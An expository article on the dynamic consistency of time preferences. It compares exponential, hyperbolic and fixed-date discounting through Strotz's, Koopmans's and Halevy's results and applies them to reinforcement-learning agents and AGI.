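# Dynamic consistency of preferences for AI agents whose objectives depend on clock time

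## What it means for preferences to be consistent over time

An agent's preferences are dynamically consistent (economists also say time-consistent) if its ranking of two options with fixed dates does not change merely because it compares them on a different date. Suppose that on Monday someone would rather have a cake on Saturday than a biscuit on Friday. If they take the biscuit when Friday comes, having learned nothing new about the cake, the biscuit or themselves, their preferences are inconsistent.

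Economists have studied dynamic consistency since the 1950s, mostly in savers and consumers, and psychologists have looked for failures of it in people and pigeons. Computer scientists came to it through reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. To weigh rewards now against rewards later, such an agent usually shrinks a reward by a constant factor for every step of waiting. *Why wait?* (2026), which compares decisions to wait in biology, economics and machine learning, reports that the field picks this factor mostly for computational convenience. This rule doesn't depend on the date, but many jobs that people might give an AI agent do. For example, a bid counts only if it arrives before the auction closes, and a briefing is useful only before the meeting.

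### Dates, delays and weights

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, set the problem up for an artificial agent. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives a reward and an observation. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might find itself in, so it amounts to a complete plan with all the contingencies filled in. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value, where the value is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect:

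V(e) = Σ w(e, p) × r(p), summed over every date p from e onwards.

Here e is the evaluation date, when the agent compares its options, and p is the payoff date, when a reward arrives. The expected reward on date p is r(p), and w(e, p) is the weight the agent gives it when evaluating at e. The delay is p − e. A payment due on 31 March has a delay of 30 days on 1 March and 10 days on 21 March.

A discount function is a schedule of such weights. Under fixed-date discounting, sometimes called absolute discounting, the weight depends only on the payoff date, so w(e, p) = W(p) and the weights do not change as time passes. Under delay-based discounting, also called relative or sliding discounting, the weight depends only on the delay, so w(e, p) = D(p − e) and the whole schedule moves forward with the present. Lattimore and Hutter also allow schedules of neither kind, such as that of an agent that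 grows more patient with age.

An agent's choice of policy depends only on the ratios between its weights. If the agent doubles every weight it uses on a given date, the value of every policy doubles too, so the best policy stays the same.

Experimenters often describe an option by its reward and its delay, without giving dates. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) defines the options it gives a language model this way. This is harmless when all the questions are asked on one date, because the delay then fixes the payoff date. However, answers collected only on 1 March, for example, cannot distinguish a preference about 31 March from a preference about thirty days from now.

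### Three discount functions

The weighted sum goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937. As Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount, Samuelson thought it arbitrary as a description of behaviour and disowned it as a guide to welfare. It caught on anyway, largely because it was simple and looked like the familiar formula for compound interest. Samuelson's discount function was exponential, and most of the later literature compares it with two rivals. With d for the delay, the three are:

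- exponential: D(d) = δ^d, with δ a constant between 0 and 1;
- hyperbolic: D(d) = 1/(1 + k × d), with k a positive constant;
- quasi-hyperbolic: D(0) = 1, and D(d) = β × δ^d for every delay of one step or more, with β also between 0 and 1.

The constant δ is the discount factor. People also quote a discount rate ρ, where δ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a factor of 0.95 a day means a rate of about 5.3% a day.

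The three discount functions differ in how much one extra step of waiting reduces a reward's weight. For the exponential agent, every step multiplies the weight by δ. For the hyperbolic agent, the reduction depends on how far off the step is. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives the figures for k = 1, where the first step cuts the weight to 1/2 of what it was and the tenth cuts it only to 10/11. The quasi-hyperbolic function puts all of the extra impatience in the first step, which multiplies the weight by βδ, while every later step multiplies it by δ. Economists like this function because it behaves roughly like the hyperbolic one and is much easier to calculate with.

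*Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) writes all three functions in terms of the delay, as is normal in economics. For the exponential function, using the payoff date instead of the delay doesn't change the agent's choices. Since δ^(p − e) equals δ^p divided by δ^e, and the divisor is the same for every reward being compared, it doesn't affect the ranking. An exponential agent can therefore count from today or from the first of January and make the same choices. (Lattimore and Hutter write the exponential weights with the payoff date and the hyperbolic ones with the delay.) With the other two functions, the agent's choices can depend on the date it counts from, so that date has to be specified.

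### 100 on day 30, or 110 on day 31

The standard example of an agent abandoning its plan is a choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 weights a reward by 1/(1 + 0.2 × delay in days). On day 0, it values the 100 at 100/7, about 14.3, and the 110 at 110/7.2, about 15.3, so it plans to wait for the 110. On day 30, it values the 100 in full and the 110, still a day away, at 110/1.2, about 91.7, so it takes the 100.

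The table follows this agent through the month, next to an exponential agent with a factor of 0.95 per day.

| Evaluation date | Hyperbolic: 100 on day 30 | Hyperbolic: 110 on day 31 | Exponential: 100 on day 30 | Exponential: 110 on day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| Day 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
| Day 26 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 81.5 | 85.1 |
| Day 30 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 104.5 |

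The hyperbolic agent is indifferent between the two rewards on day 25 and has reversed its preference by day 26. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes this reversal as the crossing of two curves, each showing the value of one reward as it draws nearer. Its everyday example is someone who always intends to save for retirement but, each time a contribution is due, prefers one more small indulgence first.

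An agent prefers the 110 whenever the extra day of waiting leaves more than 100/110, or about 0.909, of a reward's weight. For the hyperbolic agent, a day of waiting leaves 0.972 if it begins thirty days from now but 0.833 if it begins now, so the agent switches to the 100 as the rewards get closer. For the exponential agent, a day of waiting always leaves 0.95, so it never switches.

A more impatient exponential agent never switches either. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, the 110 is worth only 99 on the day the 100 falls due, so the agent prefers the 100 on every day from day 0 to day 30. It gives up 10 to receive its reward one day sooner, but its preferences are consistent over time. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, Callender argues against writers who treat exponential discounting as a form of prudence, pointing out that an exponential agent may care about almost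 nothing beyond the present moment and may carry out a ruinous plan exactly as intended.

The quasi-hyperbolic agent holds out longest and then gives way all at once. With β and δ both at 0.95, it still means to wait on day 29, when the two sums are worth 90.3 and 94.3 to it. On day 30 they are worth 100 and 99.3. (The textbook chapter *Time preference* works the same numbers with weeks in place of days.)

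These changes of mind are plan reversals, in which an agent drops the plan it earlier judged best even though it has learned nothing new. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) says that the new choice comes about "even absent new information". If the hyperbolic agent takes the 100 because it hears on day 20 that whoever owes the 110 has gone bankrupt, it has not reversed its plan, because a complete policy already specified what to do in that event. Cohen and colleagues make the same allowance for a saver who overspends because of an unexpected medical bill.

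An agent can discount hyperbolically and still have consistent preferences if it always counts from day 0, whatever the current date. Its weights then stay at 1/7 for day 30 and 1/7.2 for day 31. When day 30 comes, it compares 14.3 with 15.3, just as it did a month earlier, and waits. The curve is the same, but its input is now the date instead of the delay. Moghimi and colleagues build their hyperbolic agents this way, so a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later decision. The policy has to keep count of the steps, since the right action in the same situation may differ between step 3 and step 300. They criticize Fedus and colleagues' 2019 hyperbolic agent for leaving out this count.

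### Stationarity, time invariance and dynamic consistency

*Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) defines three properties that are easy to confuse. The notation (x, p) means a reward of x on payoff date p, and (x, p) ≽ₑ (y, q) means that on evaluation date e the agent likes x on date p at least as much as y on date q. Each property requires the ranking to still hold after a shift of some length s, but the properties differ in which dates shift.

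| Property | Dates that move | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | both payoff dates | (x, p) ≽ₑ (y, q) ⇔ (x, p + s) ≽ₑ (y, q + s) |
| Time invariance | both payoff dates and the evaluation date | (x, p) ≽ₑ (y, q) ⇔ (x, p + s) ≽ₑ₊ₛ (y, q + s) |
| Dynamic consistency | the evaluation date | (x, p) ≽ₑ (y, q) ⇔ (x, p) ≽ₑ₊ₛ (y, q) |

(In every case the evaluation date must come no later than the payoff dates.)

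Stationarity is a condition on the preferences an agent holds on a single date. If an agent with stationary preferences would wait one day for an extra ten at the end of the month, it would also wait one day for an extra ten now. The hyperbolic agent in the example violates stationarity on day 0, when it prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30 but also prefers 100 immediately to 110 the next day.

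Time invariance means that preferences over delays are the same at every evaluation date. The hyperbolic agent meets this condition. For example, its preference between 100 now and 110 tomorrow is the same on day 30 as on day 0. Halevy describes such an agent as timing its rewards with a stopwatch.

An agent's preferences are dynamically consistent if its choice between two rewards on fixed dates stays the same as time passes, so that it keeps to its plan. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from the present lacks this property. An exponential agent has it, along with stationarity and time invariance. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from day 0 is dynamically consistent but has neither of the other two properties. Halevy proves that any two of the three imply the third.

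### Static and dynamic reversals

People use "preference reversal" for two different observations. In a static reversal, the agent answers two questions on one date, and its answers violate stationarity. For example, it prefers 100 now to 110 tomorrow, but 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days. In a dynamic reversal, the agent ranks the same two rewards differently on two different dates. Callender's verdict on the static kind is "No time, no reversal," and only the dynamic kind involves an agent changing an earlier ranking.

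Researchers too often treat choices collected at one sitting as evidence that people's preferences change over time. Lattimore and Hutter, for instance, introduce their subject by saying that many people prefer the 110 at a distance and then reverse that preference thirty days later, and they cite a 1994 experiment by Green, Fristoe and Myerson. Frederick and colleagues list that experiment among those that collected both answers at one sitting, so nobody had checked what the subjects would choose a month later. They add that the static pattern implies the dynamic one if the subjects' discount function is the same on every date, a condition called time invariance. This is an assumption about the agent, and it can be false in either direction.

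The agent that counts from day 0 shows a static preference reversal but no dynamic one. On day 0 it prefers 100 immediately to 110 the next day, but prefers 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30, which is the textbook pattern. On day 30 it waits for the 110 as planned.

Frederick and colleagues describe the opposite case, an agent whose discount rate is constant across delays on any given date but changes from one date to the next. Suppose its daily discount factor is 0.95 on day 0 and 0.9 by day 30, and it can have 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31. On day 0 it plans to wait for the 110, which it values at 22.4, against 21.5 for the 100. On day 30 it takes the 100, because it now values the 110 at 99. Its answers on each date are stationary, so a questionnaire on day 0 would not reveal the inconsistency.

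Some people have stationary preferences but are inconsistent over time, and others are consistent without being stationary. Halevy gave economics students two choices, each between a payment and a slightly different one a week later. The second choice was about payments starting in four weeks, and the students made it again once the four weeks had passed. Of the 117 students in the main analysis, at stakes of about $100, 25 gave stationary answers at first and then changed their minds, while 15 gave non-stationary answers and kept to them. Judging consistency from the first day's answers alone would therefore have been wrong for about a third of the students. This is one experiment, with students and modest sums, but it suggests that a one-day test is an unsafe way to judge consistency.

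### Reasons for discounting

These definitions apply regardless of why an agent discounts. Pure discounting gives a reward less weight merely because of when it arrives, while impure discounting does so because of something that comes with time, such as risk or lost opportunities. The two can't be told apart from the weights alone. A discount factor of 0.95 a day could reflect impatience or a 5% daily chance that someone switches the agent off. In *Discounting the Future* (1994), the philosopher John Broome makes a similar distinction, using "pure" only for discounting people's well-being itself, rather than the goods they buy and sell.

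### Two agents with deadlines

Deadlines make the difference between dates and delays concrete. Consider an agent whose rewards count only if they arrive before 17:00 on Friday, and another whose rewards count only if they arrive within the next 24 hours. Both instructions sound like ordinary time limits. The Friday agent has a fixed deadline, a set date after which rewards no longer count. Its weight is 1 for every payoff date before the deadline and 0 from then on, and the evaluation date does not enter into it. The 24-hour agent has a rolling horizon, a window of set length that it always measures from the present. Its weight is 1 for every delay under 24 hours and 0 for anything longer. (Lattimore and Hutter's names for the two are "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon".)

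The Friday agent counts a reward due at 10:00 on Friday in full on Wednesday, on Thursday and on Friday morning. The 24-hour agent gives that reward no value at noon on Wednesday, when it is 46 hours away, but counts it in full at noon on Thursday, when it is 22 hours away, even though the reward itself has not changed.

By the usual static test, though, the Friday agent looks like the inconsistent one. If it is offered a choice on Wednesday between 10 at noon on Thursday and 11 at noon on Friday, it picks the 11. If both rewards are moved six hours later, it picks the 10, because the 11 now misses the deadline. This switch is a static reversal. The agent also treats the same delay differently on different days. At noon on Wednesday it gives full weight to a reward 40 hours away, but at noon on Friday it gives such a reward none. Its ranking of the original pair, however, is the same on Thursday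 morning as it was on Wednesday. Kosowsky (2024), in *Reinterpreting Delay and Procrastination*, finds the same combination of static reversals and no dynamic ones in a richer model, where a rational agent spends down a stock of resources before a fixed deadline as chances to spend arise at random.

Both agents care about time, and neither discounts at a constant rate. The economist Robert Strotz gave the best-known result on which kinds of time dependence make an agent abandon its plans. He showed in 1955 that when discounting depends only on delay, an agent's plans are sure to stay consistent only if the discounting is exponential. This result applies to the 24-hour agent but not to the Friday agent, whose weights do not depend on delay.

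## The view that only a constant discount rate is consistent

Many economists take Strotz's result to mean that a rational agent must discount at a constant rate. Samuelson introduced the constant rate in 1937, before this argument for it was made, and for a different purpose.

### Samuelson's simplification

*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income. Someone's ordinary purchases reveal which of two baskets of goods they prefer, but not by how much. Samuelson imagined giving a person a sum of money, paying interest on whatever they hadn't yet spent, and watching how they spread their spending over time. If they maximise a discounted sum of utility, their spending reveals the shape of their utility function, provided the observer knows how they discount. Samuelson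 therefore assumed a constant discount rate "for simplicity". He also suggested measuring that rate by varying the interest rate until the person spends evenly, at which point the two rates are equal.

Near the end of the paper, Samuelson remarked that such a person could reconsider at every moment, always discounting from the present, and would still spend exactly as they first planned. He was discussing what he called "a less important point", which Strotz made his main point eighteen years later.

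### Strotz's derivation

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will keep choosing it. In his model, a consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period and, on every date, chooses the plan that looks best from that date.

Suppose an agent has a stock to use over three days, and its satisfaction each day grows with the logarithm of the amount used. The best plan then divides the stock in proportion to the weights the agent gives the days. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives them weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so it plans to use a stock of 110 as 60, 30 and 20. The next day it has 50 left, but its weights for the two remaining days are now 1 and 1/2, so it wants to use 33.3 and leave 16.7 instead of the 30 and 20 it planned. An exponential agent with a factor of 1/2 and a stock of 70 plans to use 40, 20 and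 10. The next day it has 30 left, which it still divides into 20 and 10.

To derive the general result, let D(d) be the weight at delay d, always positive, with D(0) = 1. On evaluation date e, the agent compares a reward of x on date p with a reward of y on date p + 1.

1. The agent prefers the later reward if D(p + 1 − e) × y is greater than D(p − e) × x. This is the same as saying that x/y is less than the ratio R = D(p + 1 − e)/D(p − e).
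2. Suppose R differs between two evaluation dates. Then some pair of rewards has x/y between the two values of R, and the agent prefers the later reward on one date and the earlier reward on the other. A dynamically consistent agent must therefore have the same R on every evaluation date up to p.
3. On date p itself the delays are 0 and 1, so R = D(1). Call this number δ. When p is still d days away, R = D(d + 1)/D(d). Since R never changes, D(d + 1) = δ × D(d) for every d.
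4. Starting from D(0) = 1, the weights are δ, δ², δ³ and so on. Hence D(d) = δ^d, which is the exponential function.

The converse holds because an exponential agent has R = δ on every date. An agent with δ = 1, which doesn't discount at all, also passes.

Strotz reached the same conclusion with calculus and extended it beyond the case of a single stock. Satisfaction may depend on many goods, and on past and future consumption, as long as the evaluation date affects the problem only by shifting the discount function. The agent's plans then stay consistent only if the shifted discount weights are a constant multiple of the original ones, which makes the discount function exponential.

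The second step also shows how much inconsistency to expect. For the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2, R falls from 0.972 to 0.833 over the thirty days, so if the first reward is 100, the agent will plan to wait for any second reward between about 103 and 120 and then fail to wait. Smaller departures from the exponential matter much less. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a draft by Callender, describes an agent that discounts by 5% at every step except one, where it discounts by 4.99%. This agent is inconsistent too, but with a first reward of 100, the inconsistency appears only if the second reward is between about 105.25 and 105.26.

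The argument depends on the premise that weights depend only on delay, which Strotz himself called crucial. The third step uses this premise. If weights could depend on the date, a consistent agent would still need a fixed ratio between the weights on Thursday and Friday, and another between those on Friday and Saturday, but the two ratios could differ.

### Koopmans's axiom

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, arrived at the same formula using only one evaluation date. He wanted to know whether impatience follows from simpler assumptions about preferences. His agent ranks programs, which are infinite lists of what it will consume in each period.

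Koopmans's stationarity axiom concerns two programs that begin with the same item. If the agent removes that item from both and moves everything else one period earlier, its ranking must stay the same:

(a, x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (a, y₁, y₂, …) ⇔ (x₁, x₂, …) ≽ (y₁, y₂, …)

For example, HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes a planner who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow and must therefore prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31 days.

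Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, pair this axiom with one other substantial condition, that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. Given these two conditions and some technical ones, the value of a program can be written as a sum, u₀(x₀) + u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …, in which each period may have its own utility function.

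If two programs share a first item, their first terms cancel, and the agent ranks what remains by u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …. If everything moves a period earlier, it ranks the same items by u₀(x₁) + u₁(x₂) + …. Stationarity requires both sums to rank every pair of programs the same way, which is possible only if one sum is a fixed positive multiple of the other, apart from added constants. So u₁ is δ × u₀, u₂ is δ × u₁, and so on, which gives constant-rate discounting. The factor δ must be below 1, or a program that is good forever would have an infinite total.

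Koopmans's original version had a technical flaw, because applying his axioms to every conceivable program unintentionally forced utility to have an upper and a lower limit. Bleichrodt and colleagues restrict the set of programs and add a condition that the very remote future has little effect on preferences. They prove that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it discounts at a constant rate.

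*Indexical utility* (Spohn 2024) quotes Koopmans's explanation of stationarity: "the passage of time does not have an effect on preferences". This explanation goes further than the axiom, since no time passes while an agent compares programs on one date. A conclusion about the agent's later choices also requires time invariance, which, as Spohn points out, connects Koopmans's argument to Strotz's.

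### Callender's argument from neutrality

Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, thinks that stationarity has been accepted as a requirement of rationality for a mistaken reason. Economists believe that an agent who violates it will reverse its plans, so one textbook lists it among the "axioms of rationality for time discounting". But a static reversal need not lead to a dynamic one, so an agent can violate stationarity and still keep to its plans.

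Without that link, the axiom has little appeal. Callender's draft imagines a diner who would rather eat fish, vegetables and fish on three successive days than vegetables, fish and vegetables. Stationarity requires the diner to keep this preference when a day of fish is added before both menus. Someone who never wants fish two days running would switch to the second menu, and it's hard to see what is irrational about that.

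Callender offers a new foundation for stationarity, based on temporal neutrality, the view that when a good comes in someone's life has no significance in itself. (Sidgwick and Rawls are among its defenders.) Callender splits this view into two claims. The first is that it shouldn't matter whether something is past, present or future. This gives dynamic consistency, because only the present moves in that condition. The second is that the calendar date shouldn't matter. This gives time invariance, in which the rewards and the present move along the calendar together.

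Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* gives a short proof that time invariance and dynamic consistency together imply stationarity. Suppose that on day 0 an agent prefers 110 on day 1 to 100 on day 0. By time invariance, on day 30 it will prefer 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30. By dynamic consistency, it must already have that preference on day 0. Delaying both rewards by thirty days therefore does not change its ranking on day 0, and the same argument works for any rewards and dates.

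The proof is valid, but Callender doesn't present it as settling the matter, since anyone who doubts stationarity can reject one of the premises. Time invariance is the easier premise to reject, and Callender concedes that it isn't remotely plausible on its face, because people have to take anniversaries, wars and financial crashes into account.

One reply is to apply the premise only to preferences about time itself, apart from what happens on a date. Callender finds this unpromising. To test whether someone cares about the date of their birthday for its own sake, an experimenter would have to move the birth, the party and the guests to another date as well. Callender prefers the philosopher Katie Steele's proposal to include the date in the description of the good. Birthday champagne then counts as a different good from ordinary champagne, and time invariance applies to whatever time preference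 is left. This rescues the premise but weakens the conclusion, which now covers only the discounting that depends on delay. Strotz had already shown that a consistent agent must discount for delay exponentially.

Schwarz has a different objection, that time invariance can fail even when someone's tastes never change. Someone might like an occasional glass of wine but not wine every day. If they had none yesterday and will have some on day 9, they would like wine today but not on day 10. When day 10 comes they still don't want it, so they are consistent, but their preferences are neither stationary nor time-invariant. Schwarz argues that if each preference covers a whole history, including what the person has already drunk, consistency and invariance no longer imply stationarity. Callender's argument therefore works only if the value of a reward doesn't depend on what comes before or after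 it. An agent that adds up rewards of fixed sizes meets this condition, but many sensible preferences about food and drink don't.

Callender's neutral agent is also not fully neutral about time, because the argument allows the gap between two rewards to matter. The agent could, for example, discount by half every day. Callender's draft describes a stricter neutrality, under which someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would still prefer the red car if it came in a hundred years and the blue one came today. This stricter neutrality requires a discount rate of zero.

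### An argument from not knowing the date

Spohn defends the constant rate with a different argument. Suppose an agent isn't sure whether a given date is two days away or three. It should value a reward on that date at the average of its values for the two delays, weighted by how likely each is. Spohn then assumes that the discount for one further day must equal one of the two discounts the agent would apply if it knew the date. But averaging puts this discount between the two, so it can equal one of them only if they are the same. Repeating the argument for other delays gives a constant rate.

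The argument depends mostly on the added assumption. If a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 thinks a reward is equally likely to be delayed by zero days or one day, a further day's delay leaves about 0.56 of the reward's value. If the agent knew the initial delay, the figure would be 0.50 for zero days or 0.67 for one day. It's not obvious why an agent that averages values under uncertainty should object to an intermediate discount, and Spohn is unsure how much the argument adds to the older ones.

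### From economics to AI

The constant discount factor of reinforcement learning is Samuelson's formula. It is convenient because the value of all rewards from today onwards is today's reward plus δ times the value of all rewards from tomorrow onwards. An agent can therefore improve its estimate of the value of one situation by using its estimate for the next, and if the task doesn't depend on the date, the agent needn't keep track of it. An agent that discounts hyperbolically from the present can't calculate value this way, because tomorrow it will weigh the remaining rewards in different proportions than it does today.

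Rationality alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will discount at a constant rate. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, warn theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's) against assuming that it does. These theorists often borrow economists' model of a rational agent and tend to adopt the constant rate along with it. But economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without cycles and picks the one it ranks highest. An agent can meet this definition on both Monday and Tuesday even if its ranking changes in between.

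Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of an agent that weights money by 1/(1 + delay in days). On Monday, it values a payment of 16 due on Tuesday at 8 and a payment of 30 due on Wednesday at 10, so it prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the payments are worth 16 and 15 to it, so it takes the 16. They acknowledge that an agent able to borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will compare sums of money at a constant rate. But this doesn't determine how the agent discounts satisfaction, and Strotz had warned against confusing the two.

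Miller and Yampolskiy consider how likely an AGI is to have inconsistent preferences under three ways it might get its utility function. If the function emerges unpredictably from the code, they think it will almost certainly be inconsistent, since most ways of discounting are. If the AGI copies human preferences, it may copy their inconsistency too. If programmers can choose the function, they urge them to choose consistent preferences, which would make alignment somewhat simpler. The "almost certainly" in the first case is too strong. Most discount functions that depend on delay are inconsistent, but nobody has shown that the weights in an unplanned utility function would depend on delay.

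Their own paper describes a consistent agent without a constant discount rate. They suggest that an AGI could repair its preferences by changing its weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where t is the delay and m is the time since the change. If the agent does this on Monday, on Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits for the 30. Since t + m is the payoff date counted from the day of the change, the agent has switched to fixed-date discounting.

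### Weights that depend on the date

Strotz's formula already allowed preferences to depend on the date. He observed that he might give extra weight to drinking champagne on 26 September either because of how far off that day is or because it is his birthday. He put the birthday's weight in the utility function, not the discount function.

In the notation used here, the weight becomes w(e, p) = B(p) × D(p − e), where B(p) is the importance of the date itself. The ratio between the weights of two neighbouring dates now includes the factor B(p + 1)/B(p), which is the same on every evaluation date and so cancels when the agent's earlier and later rankings are compared. For the agent to be consistent, D must still be exponential, but B can have any shape. For example, B can be ten times higher on a birthday or drop to 0 at the Friday agent's deadline. In Miller and Yampolskiy's repaired agent,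 B follows the hyperbolic curve and D is 1 at every delay.

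## The view that fixed weights on calendar dates are consistent

An agent whose weights depend only on the payoff date can discount heavily in one week and hardly at all in the next, and still keep to its plans. On this view, the shape of the discount function causes inconsistency only in agents that measure time from the present, because the present keeps moving.

Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, contrasts "absolute" time (the date) with "relativistic" time (the number of years from now). In the paper's example, a parent in 2008 plans an eight-year-old daughter's spending. The parent expects the daughter's impatience to change, and so discounts at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% a year from then to 2025.

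Suppose the daughter can have 100 in 2016 or 107 in 2017. In 2008 the parent discounts the year between them at 5%, which makes the 107 worth 101.9 in 2016 terms, so the parent plans to wait. In 2016 the rate for that year is still 5%, and the plan stands. Now suppose the parent instead always discounts the next seven years at 10% and the ten after that at 5%, counting from the current date. In 2008 this rule gives the same rates. But in 2016 the coming year is one of the next seven, so the parent discounts it at 10%. The 107 is then worth only 97.3, and the parent takes the 100.

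The discount rates don't have to fall over time. Rasmusen might plan with a rate of 3% for the present and 15% for 2058 because he expects to be senile by then and barely aware of consuming anything. Weights that depend on distance from the present can also make patient people inconsistent. Someone who always cares little about the current year and a lot about later ones will plan in 2010 to consume a lot in 2015, then put it off when 2015 arrives.

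Rasmusen regards a constant discount rate as only a simplification for an agent with fixed-date weights, like assuming a single interest rate when long and short bonds pay different ones. An agent with delay-based weights needs a constant rate to avoid reversing its plans.

Rasmusen calls every fixed-date scheme "exponential", whatever its rates. One of the paper's tables applies the word to a hyperbola, 1/(1 + 0.1 × t), with t counted from a fixed year and yearly rates that fall from 10% to 7%. So Rasmusen's claim that any discounting except exponential discounting leads to inconsistency is about weights that move with the present. Most economists reserve "exponential" for a constant rate, and in that sense the claim would contradict the example of the daughter.

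### The hyperbola counted from day 0

The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 that always counts from day 0 also has fixed-date weights, so it still waits for the 110 when day 30 comes. On every evaluation date, it gives day 31 a weight of 7/7.2, or about 0.97, relative to day 30.

Plans with several steps hold up too. The hyperbolic agent with k = 1 and a stock of 110 planned to use 60, 30 and 20 over three days, but on the second day it wanted to split the remaining 50 into 33.3 and 16.7. If it keeps counting from day 0, its weights for the last two days are still 1/2 and 1/3, and it divides the 50 into 30 and 20 as planned. What it used on the first day adds the same amount to the value of every plan still open to it, so the best way to use the rest is simply the rest of the best plan. (Lattimore and Hutter prove a general version of this for reward-maximising agents.)

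Because this k = 0.2 agent counts from day 0, its answer changes if someone asks it every day whether it wants 100 now or 110 tomorrow. It takes the 100 up to day 4, is indifferent on day 5 and waits from day 6 onwards. Each day's question concerns a different pair of dates, and on day 0 the agent would already have given the same answer about each pair, so it hasn't changed its mind.

An observer who sees only what an agent uses each day may not be able to tell whether its weights are fixed to calendar dates. The k = 1 agent that counts from the present ends up using 60, 33.3 and 16.7. An agent with fixed weights of 1, 0.556 and 0.278 on the three days would plan those same amounts from the start and keep to them. Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, proves that a matching fixed-weight agent always exists for a common family of utility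 functions when the interest rate is constant. The two agents would answer differently if asked on day 0 how to divide 50 between the last two days. The agent that counts from the present would choose 30 and 20, while the fixed-date agent would choose 33.3 and 16.7.

Feigenbaum concludes that non-exponential discounting is at worst a benign departure from rationality. This seems too generous a judgment of the agent that counts from the present, because on day 0 it would have given up a little of its stock to make sure it stuck to its plan of 60, 30 and 20.

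### Any two of the properties imply the third

Halevy's theorem explains why a consistent agent without a constant rate has to answer the same question differently on different dates. Take two rewards, x on date p and y on date q, and a shift of length s. Now consider three statements:

- A: on date e, the agent likes x on date p at least as much as y on date q.
- B: on date e, the agent likes x on date p + s at least as much as y on date q + s.
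- C: on date e + s, the agent likes x on date p + s at least as much as y on date q + s.

A and B differ only in their payoff dates, so stationarity means that they are either both true or both false, which makes them equivalent. B and C differ only in their evaluation date, so dynamic consistency makes them equivalent. A and C differ by the same shift in the payoff dates and the evaluation date, so time invariance makes them equivalent. Any two of these equivalences imply the third. Since the rewards, the dates and the shift were arbitrary, any two of the properties also imply the third.

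An agent can therefore have all three properties, one of them or none, but never exactly two. So a consistent agent that violates stationarity must also violate time invariance.

The table applies the three statements, phrased as questions, to five agents, using rewards of 100 and 110 and a shift of thirty days. The fixed-deadline agent gives full weight to every day through day 30 and none to later days.

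| Agent | On day 0: 100 now or 110 tomorrow? (A) | On day 0: 100 on day 30 or 110 on day 31? (B) | On day 30: 100 now or 110 tomorrow? (C) | Properties it has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, factor 0.95 a day | 110 | 110 | 110 | all three |
| Hyperbola counted from the present | 100 | 110 | 100 | time invariance only |
| Hyperbola counted from day 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | dynamic consistency only |
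| Fixed deadline at the end of day 30 | 110 | 100 | 100 | dynamic consistency only |
| Factor of 0.95 on day 0 and 0.9 by day 30 | 110 | 110 | 100 | stationarity only |

Halevy's students answered the same three questions, with weeks in place of days and a range of later payments. One set of answers can show that an agent lacks a property but not that the agent has it, so filling in the last column requires knowing the discount functions.

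The fixed-deadline agent and the hyperbolic agent that counts from day 0 have almost opposite attitudes to waiting. On day 0, the hyperbolic agent won't wait a day now but will at the end of the month, and the deadline agent does the reverse. They still have the same properties because each compares day 30 with day 31 in the same way on every date.

### Wine and time invariance

The time invariance condition in Halevy's theorem requires more than that tastes stay the same. Schwarz's occasional wine drinker wants a glass today but not on day 10, after a glass on day 9. The drinker's taste never changes, but these preferences violate time invariance because the condition takes no account of what came before. The theorem therefore does not show that a consistent agent must discount at a constant rate unless its tastes change.

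Schwarz also accuses Halevy of tacitly assuming separability, which means that the value of a reward on one date doesn't depend on what the agent gets on other dates. Halevy denies in a footnote that he places any such restriction on preferences, but Schwarz thinks the footnote is false.

Halevy is right about the proof, which works for any ranking. The drinker is not a counterexample. The drinker's preferences are consistent but not stationary, so the theorem implies that they violate time invariance, and they do.

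Schwarz's complaint is stronger as an objection to the notation. "Wine on day 10" could mean wine on that day and on no other. The theorem then applies, but it is of little use for people who also drink on day 9. If the phrase instead means wine on day 10 along with whatever else the drinker expects, it describes different situations depending on the date, and time invariance requires the agent to ignore the difference.

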